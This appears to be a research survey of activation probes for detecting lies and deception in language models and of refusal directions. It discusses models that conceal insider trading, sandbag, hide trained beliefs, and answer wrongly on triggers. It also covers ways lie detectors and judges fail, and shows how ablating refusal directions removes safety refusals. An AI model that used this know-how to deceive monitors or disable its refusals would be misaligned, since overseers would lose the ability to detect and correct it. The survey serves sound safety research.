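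The main evidence against even this limited claim comes from the benchmark by Srey and colleagues, where entropy probes fell below chance across datasets. The relation between entropy and error may reverse between some datasets, or it may be so weak that training picks the wrong sign. Treating high entropy as a sign of error on all seven datasets, without any training, would help distinguish these explanations. The success of Internal Variance also doesn't settle whether output probabilities are the general ingredient, because two of its three numbers come from activations.

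Like semantic entropy, token entropy misses errors that a model makes confidently. In the examples that Srey and colleagues examined by hand, their probes also missed some of these errors.

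## Lying and deception

A model can lie while being certain of the truth, so a detector of uncertainty may miss the lie. A truth probe can also miss a lie, because a model with a mistaken belief can lie by saying something true. A lie detector needs information about both what the model says and what it believes, and a transcript shows only what it says.

### Evidence of belief

To label an answer as a lie, researchers usually infer the model's belief from its answer to the same question under a neutral prompt. The method is reasonable for well-known facts, but Smith and colleagues describe several ways it can fail.

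The prompt may change the model's belief along with its answer, in which case the model contradicts itself but is sincere both times. Role-play is also ambiguous, because a model that plays a con artist in a story may be following an instruction without trying to make the user believe anything.

A model can also give a false answer by reflex, without planning to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Such a model has probably learned a response to the name, not a plan to mislead her. They compare this to an opossum playing dead when threatened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. To find out which comparison fits a model, researchers have to run further experiments, such as changing what the listener seems to know and checking whether the model's answer changes.

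A benchmark may mix lies with reflexes and role-play, so when a probe doesn't fire on part of it, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying there, not that the probe fails to generalize. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition than some earlier work, counting a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. Knowing the truth in some other context isn't enough, because a probe uses only the activations from this one.

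### Instruction pairs

The standard way to train a deception probe sidesteps the labelling problem. The researcher labels the instruction that precedes a reply, not the reply itself. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the procedure in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. Then insert the same reply after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
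3. Drop the last five tokens of the reply, so that it breaks off before the claim becomes true or false, for example at "The blue whale is the".
4. Record the activation at each remaining token, and train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came first.
5. To score a new response, average the probe's scores over its tokens.

The two replies are identical, so the probe can't rely on their wording and must use differences that the instruction causes in the activations of the words that follow. Those differences may reflect an intention to deceive, the idea of a dishonest character, or just the mention of deception in the prompt. The researcher supplies the replies used to train the probe, so none of them results from a decision by the model to lie.

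Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe this way and tested it on much richer scenarios, including ones where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on such datasets, and at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless responses, it caught at least 96% of the deceptive ones.

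Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the second figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The detector scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all harmless responses. When they set the threshold from whole-response scores instead, detection on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. This may be because pooling gives long responses more weight, so short harmless responses with high averages barely affected the original threshold. The correction doesn't change the AUROC.

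### Perfect transfer with one template

Differences between prompts could explain the perfect transfer across topics in *Rift*, even without a general lie detector. Every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe could therefore score perfectly on every topic by detecting the invitation to play rather than the lie.

The lie prompts in *Rift* were also longer than the honest ones, so some later experiments padded the honest prompts with meaningless filler. Transfer from English to four other languages remained perfect. Transfer between models was less robust. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.96 on Phi-3-mini without the filler and close to 0 with it. *Rift* could not determine whether the earlier success had depended on prompt length or whether the filler disrupted Phi-3's activations.

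In the more informative experiment, Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a different template, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false, and then did the reverse. To compare models whose activations have different sizes, Nyoma replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to 48 neutral prompts. The average AUROC was 0.873 when training and test examples came from the same model family and 0.821 when they came from different families, so the probes pick up something besides the wording of one prompt. But both templates are games in which the prompt calls for a falsehood, so the motive for lying changed much less than the wording.

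### Liars' Bench

A harder test needs lies with different motives. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* for this purpose. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses, all on-policy, from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. There are seven datasets, though not every model has all of them:

| Dataset | The lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model states false facts because the prompt tells it to. |
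| Convincing game | The model makes a false claim about itself, such as being human, to convince the user. |
| Insider trading | The model conceals that it traded on inside information. |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject. |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to such a question. |
| Gender secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender. |
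| Soft trigger | A fine-tuned model answers wrongly when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. |

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the benchmark's results for an instruction-pair probe on Llama. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 on the convincing game, 0.95 on instructed deception and 0.93 on insider trading, but only 0.45 on the gender secret, 0.41 on harm-pressure choice and 0.12 on the knowledge reports. The probe therefore works when the scenario asks for or encourages a lie, but it usually ranks lies in the knowledge reports as more honest than the honest answers.

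The choice of layer matters as much here as it did for negated statements. The 0.12 comes from layer 20 of 80. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, its AUROC reached 0.936 on the knowledge reports but fell to 0.338 on insider trading, so neither layer works for both.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven kinds of probe on Mistral and four of these datasets. At both depths they tried, an ordinary logistic regression trained on other lies scored below 0.15 on the knowledge reports. A probe trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half scored 0.94 or more on every dataset except harm-pressure choice, where it scored 0.75 and 0.82. The comparison isn't exact, because the second probe used activations from a follow-up question asking whether the response was deceptive. The activations contain information that separates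 lies from honest answers in each dataset, but a probe trained on other lies doesn't detect it.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) suggests that a universal detector may need more expressive probes and more varied training data. Expressiveness alone didn't help in tests by Moustafa and colleagues, where a classifier that also used products of activation entries averaged 0.42 across datasets and depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) gave small neural networks activations from progressively more layers. The extra layers didn't always help detect kinds of lie that were absent from training, although larger networks did.

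Some of the failures may come from the labels, since even a perfect lie detector would score poorly if many of them were wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety training to check the hazardous questions behind the two harm-pressure datasets, and estimated that about a third have wrong or ambiguous reference answers. On harm-pressure choice, their check conflicted with 13% of the labels on Llama's honest answers and 34% of those on its supposed lies.

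### Matching the probe to the deception

If different kinds of deception have different representations, a probe trained on the kind it is meant to detect should do better than a generic one. Natarajan and colleagues first tested which training choices matter by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

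They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, not the content of what the model says. The small effect of the facts is consistent with the easy transfer across topics in *Rift*. But the 70.6% doesn't by itself show that different kinds of deception need different probes, because some instructions might produce better probes for every kind.

The next experiment addresses this. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for sixteen kinds of deception, such as white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, along with 34 pairs that only varied the phrasing. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of on-policy responses:

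| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound on what choosing among these probes can achieve, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best probe for each dataset. A monitor in deployment has no such labels. Reporting the highest score also inflates the figure by chance. The smallest dataset has 27 lies and 27 honest answers, and at that size an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If sixteen equally good probes had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.13 better than it was. The actual inflation is smaller because the probes' scores are correlated and most of the datasets are larger.

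Some of the gain is more than luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of sixteen probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of the 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight. These test sets were easier to match than real lies would be, because their prompts directly asked for that kind of deception.

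Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data from this work on 31 other models. The probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains for some models and large losses for others. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.) Varied instructions therefore don't reliably solve the problem.

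In one of the failures that Natarajan and colleagues examined, a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to state outright falsehoods did not. The default probe did worse than chance on the dataset of lies told under this kind of pressure. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it detects a departure from the behavior that the prompt would lead one to expect, which resembles the mixture of truth and expectation that Ying and colleagues found with their inverted examples.

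### Lies and honest denials in the same words

The answer "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in the knowledge reports are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers claim knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues point out that flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies, even if the probe was trained on it.

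Al Zami and colleagues tested two directions, neither of which needs labelled lies. For the persona direction, the model answered thirty questions in each of many roles. Some roles were deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and some were honest, such as a fact checker. They added characters who deny knowing things they know, along with honest counterparts. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over the honest roles from the average over the deceptive ones.

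The knowledge direction is the difference between the model's average activations on 60 questions it can answer and 60 that nobody can answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers followed every question with the same scripted reply denying knowledge of the answer, which is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Because the reply is always the same, the difference should reflect whether the model knows the answer.

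They then compared lies with honest denials that had the same wording. On Llama, there were 78 lies and 112 honest responses, all of them the sentence "I do not know the answer." They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same examples. In the table, "transfer" is the average AUROC on datasets other than the training dataset. The persona direction is fixed in advance, so training only sets its sign and scale.

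| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, probe trained on one dataset | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Transfer, persona direction | 0.916 | 0.453 | 0.810 | 0.921 |
| Same wording, persona direction | 0.721 | 0.518 | 0.760 | 0.624 |
| Same wording, knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.585 |
| Same wording, 97.5th percentile of random directions | 0.733 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.622 |

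The persona direction transferred much better than an ordinary probe in three of the four models, but worse in Qwen. When the wording was the same, the persona direction did about as well as the best random directions or worse. The knowledge direction beat the random directions clearly in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma. The Gemma test is the weakest because it includes only 34 lies and matches only the opening sentence.

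The random directions reached a surprisingly high AUROC of 0.733. In a sample the size of Llama's, scores unrelated to the labels would rarely exceed about 0.58. The lies and honest denials must therefore differ in some other way that affects many directions at once. One likely difference is in the questions. Because the model knows the answers to some and not to others, the two groups may differ in topic or difficulty. The knowledge direction has the same problem, since a classifier given only the text could tell the answerable questions in that test from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues say that their results are consistent with a direction that tracks what the model knows but don't establish that there is one.

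Even detectors that were good at ranking lies above honest answers missed most of the lies when the threshold was strict. Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers, which is an easier test than setting it in advance. The persona direction caught 47% of the lies from Llama, 43% from Gemma, 14% from Mistral and 2% from Qwen, and none of the six detectors they compared caught half of any model's lies. When the threshold was instead set on ordinary requests, the instruction-pair probe at layer 40 of Llama caught none of the 139 knowledge-report lies, despite its AUROC of 0.936.

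*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that use tools. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be close to 1 even if many lies score no higher than the few highest-scoring harmless cases.

### Told to lie and trained to lie

In most of these experiments, the prompt includes a request or encouragement to lie. The greater safety concern is a model that has acquired an aim in training and lies to conceal it. Cooney and colleagues tested the same detectors on both kinds of lie.

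The researchers studied lies prompted by instructions in 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions after one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or 64 that encourage honesty, and the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. To study trained lies, they fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to produce 13 "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately instilled behaviour. One kind knows the user's gender and denies it, another underperforms on mathematics questions in English, and another invents academic citations.

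They compared four detectors:

- An instruction-pair probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- A follow-up probe, which uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?". Its training examples include lies that the model then confesses and lies that it then denies, so the probe can't treat every "no" as a sign of honesty.
- A classifier that asks fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions after the response and uses the log-probabilities (logprobs) of the two answers, without any activations.
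- A judge, a separate language model that reads the response together with the reasoning the model wrote before it.

All four did better on prompted lies as models became more capable. On trained lies, the first three did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
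| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. Cooney and colleagues say the prompted figures come from the same models before fine-tuning, but their separate results for those two models differ somewhat (0.84 and 0.95 for the instruction-pair probe). The drop is large with either set of figures.

Balanced accuracy is low partly because the researchers set each threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary responses. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1% on the new questions, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean catching only about 5% of the lies. The instruction-pair probe still ranks a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75).

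A further test suggests that the detectors fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues took a Qwen model without the model organisms' fine-tuning and gave it the gender secret as an instruction in the prompt. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it fails to detect this kind of lie even when the lie is prompted. The follow-up probe reached 0.85, so its lower score on the model organisms probably comes from the fine-tuning. A detector may therefore have to generalise across both the subject of the lie and how the model was made to tell it, whether by prompting or fine-tuning.

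### Why verification favours the judge

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, well above the other detectors. Whether this is evidence against probes depends partly on how Cooney and colleagues established that the models were lying.

A model fine-tuned to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may have learned it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found only limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they are supposed to hide. For their own model organisms, they kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. In a typical case, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then denies it in the answer.

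This makes the test circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. A test set of verified lies therefore contains only lies that some method can detect. Here that method is reading the model's reasoning, which the judge also does, so the selection necessarily favours the judge. On prompted lies, the judge did well with most models but scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B, which don't normally write out their reasoning before answering. Its advantage would probably disappear with a model that kept its reasoning hidden.

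Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the hidden beliefs appeared outside the training examples. They asked the gender-secret models to translate sentences into French, where the form of a verb or adjective can depend on the speaker's gender, and posed other questions that involve gender only indirectly. The versions built on the two Qwen models used the trained gender in 60% and 78% of cases, and the male version from Liars' Bench did so in 49%. If the belief is that unstable, the score of 0.45 on that dataset may reflect the model as much as the probe.

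Al Zami and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models' transcripts to the original models, which had never learned the hidden behaviour, and tested the same kind of direction in them. On Llama's soft-trigger datasets, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of about 0.94 in both the fine-tuned and the original models. The lies must therefore be detectable from the text alone, so a high score on these datasets is no evidence that the detector picks up a hidden belief.

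### One property or a family

The best evidence that different lies share a representation comes from testing probes on datasets left out of their training. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five sets of lies from Llama and tested each on a sixth. The average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single set, and it rose to 0.915 when the knowledge reports were excluded. These results suggest that most of these lies have something in common, and the results from the instruction pairs also support this. Natarajan and colleagues found that their sixteen deception probes fell into four groups according to how strongly their scores correlated. Six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave nearly the same ranking, while the probe for counterfeit evidence was in a group by itself.

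However, the shared signal may not be deception. Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction from flatterer and blunt-critic roles, with no deceptive roles. Excluding the knowledge reports, it transferred better than their persona direction (0.936 compared with 0.917). Since it works without examples of deception, it probably tracks something broader, such as whether the model is playing a part meant to please or influence the listener.

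Intervention experiments leave the same doubt. Al Zami and colleagues added the persona direction to Llama's activations in 27 scenarios where the model had an unfavourable fact to hide. Disclosure fell from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two random directions had little effect. The model also adopted the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may have reduced disclosure by changing the model's style. In Nyoma's *Rift*, adding a lie direction to the activations for eight honest answers never produced a coherent lie, and subtracting it from the activations for eight lies never restored the truth.

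Some of the remaining failures may come from the probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests earlier probes for confounders, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) restricts probes to selected components of the activations. But the failures also follow a pattern, in which probes transfer well among lies that a prompt requests or encourages, and badly to denials of knowledge, sycophantic lies and lies instilled by training.

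On current evidence, deception is better described as several related properties than as one. The best-supported element they share is that the model adopts a role that calls for misleading someone. A model can adopt such a role and still tell the truth, as in the Boeing spokesperson example, so a detector of the role would raise a false alarm. The detector would also miss lies that a model tells without adopting such a role.

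## Refusal

Refusal is easier to study than lying because researchers can label it from the reply, without inferring what the model believes. Most experiments steer a model along a direction or ablate that direction. They mainly test whether the direction has the same effect across domains, and provide less evidence about whether a refusal detector would transfer between them.

### One direction for harmful requests

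A refusal direction is usually a difference of means, the average activation for requests a model refuses minus the average for requests it accepts, measured at a token just before the reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) claimed that a single direction of this kind controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate examples.

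Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Ablating the direction made these refusals much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

These results show that each model has at least one direction that controls the refusal of harmful requests. A model may have others, because the method selects only one good candidate. Every request in the refused group was harmful, so the results don't cover refusals for other reasons, such as a missing attachment or a task the model can't do. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say that the meaning of the direction is unclear. It could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

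### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for further directions by numerical optimisation instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it affect refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests alone. Whole regions of activation space met these conditions. They call such a region a cone, and define it as all the directions

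r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to one another. The coefficients can't be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction would work against the others. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂, and every direction in it induces refusal.

All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested had cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. Higher-dimensional cones were less reliable because more of the directions sampled from them had little effect. Reliability fell faster with dimension in the smaller Qwen models.

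Ablating a direction b₁ can reduce activation along a perpendicular direction b₂, because how much a later layer writes along b₂ may depend on the activation along b₁. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions reduced activation along the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, under which two directions are "representationally independent" if ablating one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this criterion, although each additional one had a weaker effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together affected refusal more than ablating fewer, which suggests that they contribute separately. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* similarly reports that Llama 3 8B has one dominant direction that governs refusal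 and several smaller, distinct ones.

Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions in their cone on harmful requests and toward the same target replies, so the directions may all produce one kind of refusal. The cone is therefore not evidence that different kinds of request use different directions. It does show that two perpendicular directions can both make a model refuse, so a low cosine between refusal directions from two domains doesn't mean that they have different effects.

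### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared refusals given for different reasons. They computed eleven directions in each of three chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B:

| Reason for refusing | Kinds of request |
|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General harmful requests (two sets), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
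| Missing ability | Tasks the model can't do, questions that treat the model as a person |
| Missing information | Incomplete requests, indeterminate requests |
| Over-refusal | Requests from XSTest, a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests that look harmful |

The last label is misleading. According to the paper's appendix, the XSTest direction compares unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them, so it is another safety direction, not one for mistaken refusals.

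Each direction came from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it averaged 0.71 among the seven safety directions and 0.64 among the four non-safety directions, compared with 0.42 between the two groups. The cosine between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes was 0.92.

Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from other samples of the same kind of request, the cosine similarities averaged 0.97 to 0.99. Some kinds have only about 50 requests, so their samples overlapped, but the kinds with more than a thousand gave equally high values.

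A cosine of 0.5 is still weak evidence that two kinds of refusal share anything. Every direction except the XSTest one is computed by subtracting the average of the same harmless requests, which makes the directions more alike. If the harmless requests average (0,0,1) and two kinds of refused request average (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), the refusal directions are (1,0,−1) and (0,1,−1). Their cosine is 0.5, even though the two refused groups are as far from each other as from the harmless one. The XSTest direction, which has its own harmless requests, has an average cosine of only 0.12 with the four non-safety directions, compared with 0.47 for the other safety directions.

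### The same trade-off from different directions

Steering provides better evidence of what the directions share. Joad and colleagues steered the models along each direction and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group whichever direction they used. This similarity is weak evidence that the directions share anything, because refusal rates this high would hide differences between them.

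The directions do differ at moderate strength. At a setting of 30 on the paper's scale, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 56 to 82% of harmless requests, compared with 38 to 40% for the non-safety directions. But the difference is mainly in how strong the steering has to be. The table compares six directions at strengths where Gemma refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests:

| Direction | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
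|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| XSTest | 30 | 95% | 65% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Tasks the model can't do | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Indeterminate requests | 60 | 98% | 71% |

At a given over-refusal rate, all six directions produce nearly the same refusal rate on harmful requests. This comparison isn't very sensitive, because those refusal rates are already close to 100%. At the weakest setting, Gemma refused only 20 to 29% of the harmless requests, although Joad and colleagues had chosen the test set so that Gemma refused half of them without steering. This discrepancy is unexplained, so the comparisons between directions are more reliable than the absolute rates.

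Ablation separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, safety refusals mostly disappeared, but refusals of requests that were incomplete, indeterminate or beyond the model's abilities partly persisted. Removing a direction derived from a single kind of request also usually had much less effect than adding it. This would be expected if a model has several routes to refusal, since activating any one would make it refuse, while removing one would leave the others.

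### Differences in wording

The choice of direction does affect how the model refuses. Joad and colleagues asked a model "How can I steal money from an old lady?" and steered it along different directions. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, the model replied that an AI assistant isn't capable of stealing, and with the direction for requests for help with crimes, it replied that stealing is wrong.

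They also used a language model to classify the reasons given in 25 refusals per direction. In Gemma, every refusal cited a lack of ability when steered along the direction for tasks the model can't do, and 76% cited an unclear request when steered along the direction for incomplete requests. The reasons matched the steering direction less consistently in the other models. In Llama, for example, safety was the most common reason (48%) under the "treating the model as a person" direction.

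The wording might depend on the subject of the training requests rather than the reason for refusing. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because each kind of request covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all eleven kinds. Joad and colleagues also rewrote requests to change the reason for refusing but keep the subject, then recomputed the directions. When they rewrote safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites produced increases of only four to seven, which could be chance, and two produced none. The experiment shows that changing the reason can change the direction even when the subject stays the same, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

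To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split Gemma's activations into 16,384 features. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on accepted harmless ones. Steering with the top ten features again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while steering with random features had much weaker effects. They describe a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, and more specialised ones that shape the style of the reply, for example by adding a legal disclaimer or saying briefly that the request makes no sense.

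The size of the core is uncertain. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds. But in the sparse autoencoder that *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used for the same model, only about 91 features are active at a time. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many features that hardly distinguish refused from accepted requests, and tie-breaking in the ranking could put the same ones on every list. The meaning of the shared features is also unclear. A language model labelled one "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" on requests for help with crimes.

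Khindkar and Povarova tested the effect on wording more directly. They took requests about the model itself that Gemma 2 9B already refuses, such as "What is your system prompt?", and added the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and neutral requests. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave 1.1 to 2.2. The reverse intervention had a smaller effect. When they added the direction for requests about the model to harmful requests, phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.2 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

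Khindkar and Povarova also trained a linear classifier to separate each category from neutral requests. The two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.25. The direction for harmful requests had a cosine of 0.68 with the usual refusal direction, and the direction for requests about the model had a cosine of 0.24 with it. They conclude that the usual direction is a mixture of components aligned with these categories, but the evidence for this is weak. They computed the usual direction from harmful and neutral requests only, so its small overlap with the direction for requests about the model may come from the neutral requests that both use. Each classifier also had only ten requests per category, few enough that some direction in 3,584 dimensions will always separate them perfectly. The intervention on wording is the stronger result, and they reproduced it in Gemma 2 2B.

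### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction computed from the difference between the two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these properties in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by also using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

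Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests were closer to refused harmful ones, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, accepted harmful requests were closer to accepted harmless ones, so the activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. In Llama 2, they found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt.

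Steering along either direction can make a model refuse, so they needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers:

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Toward harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Toward refusal | No |
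| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Toward refusal | No |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that adding the refusal direction makes the model less certain that the request is harmful. If the direction represented harm, adding it would have the opposite effect. The result also suggests that the direction may promote words such as "No" and "Sorry" instead of a decision to decline. A reader of an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that a true refusal would decline to answer the question about harm. The person who replied agreed that the effect may be shallower and act directly on the words.

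A refusal direction computed at the end of the prompt therefore indicates what the model will do, not whether the request is harmful. A detector based on it would miss harmful requests that the model is about to accept, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. Probes for malicious requests need a signal of harmfulness instead. That signal may be less general, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

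Joad and colleagues' results in Gemma complicate this account. They computed a direction from refused and accepted harmless requests, so that harmfulness couldn't contribute to it. Its cosine similarity with the usual direction, which is computed from refused harmful and accepted harmless requests, was only about 0.10. If both directions represented refusal alone, they should be nearly parallel. The usual direction may therefore reflect a good deal of harmfulness even at the end of the prompt, or the model may refuse harmless requests in a different way. Some refusals of harmless requests were also ambiguous, because the automatic judge counted replies that asked for clarification as refusals. A low cosine doesn't rule out transfer, so a better test would check whether harmless requests that the model refuses score higher on the usual direction than those it accepts.

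### Refusal across languages

Translation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning, so it tests whether a refusal direction depends on surface features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed refusal directions in several of these languages, excluding harmful requests that didn't trigger a refusal.

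The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. An English direction affected refusals in every language in every model tested, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai did the same in three models. These languages span different scripts and families, so the directions can't depend much on particular words. But the kinds of harmful request stayed the same, so this is evidence that the directions generalize across languages, not across reasons for refusing.

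Models refuse less reliably in some languages than in others, even when the languages share a refusal direction. The three models complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests in English, but with 57 to 83% in the least protected language. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 to 0.32 for the four other languages they compared.

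Their numbers don't fit this explanation well. In Llama, the least protected language scored 0.32, higher than German at 0.22, although the model refused almost all harmful requests in German. The least protected language also scored higher than German in Qwen, and it had the lowest score only in Gemma. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers a different explanation, reporting that a harmfulness direction computed from well-resourced languages still separates harmful from harmless requests in less-resourced ones, even when the model doesn't refuse. Adding the direction can restore refusals, but the amount needed differs between groups of languages. In these cases, the model seems to represent the harm without acting on it, as in Zhao and colleagues' examples of accepted harmful requests.

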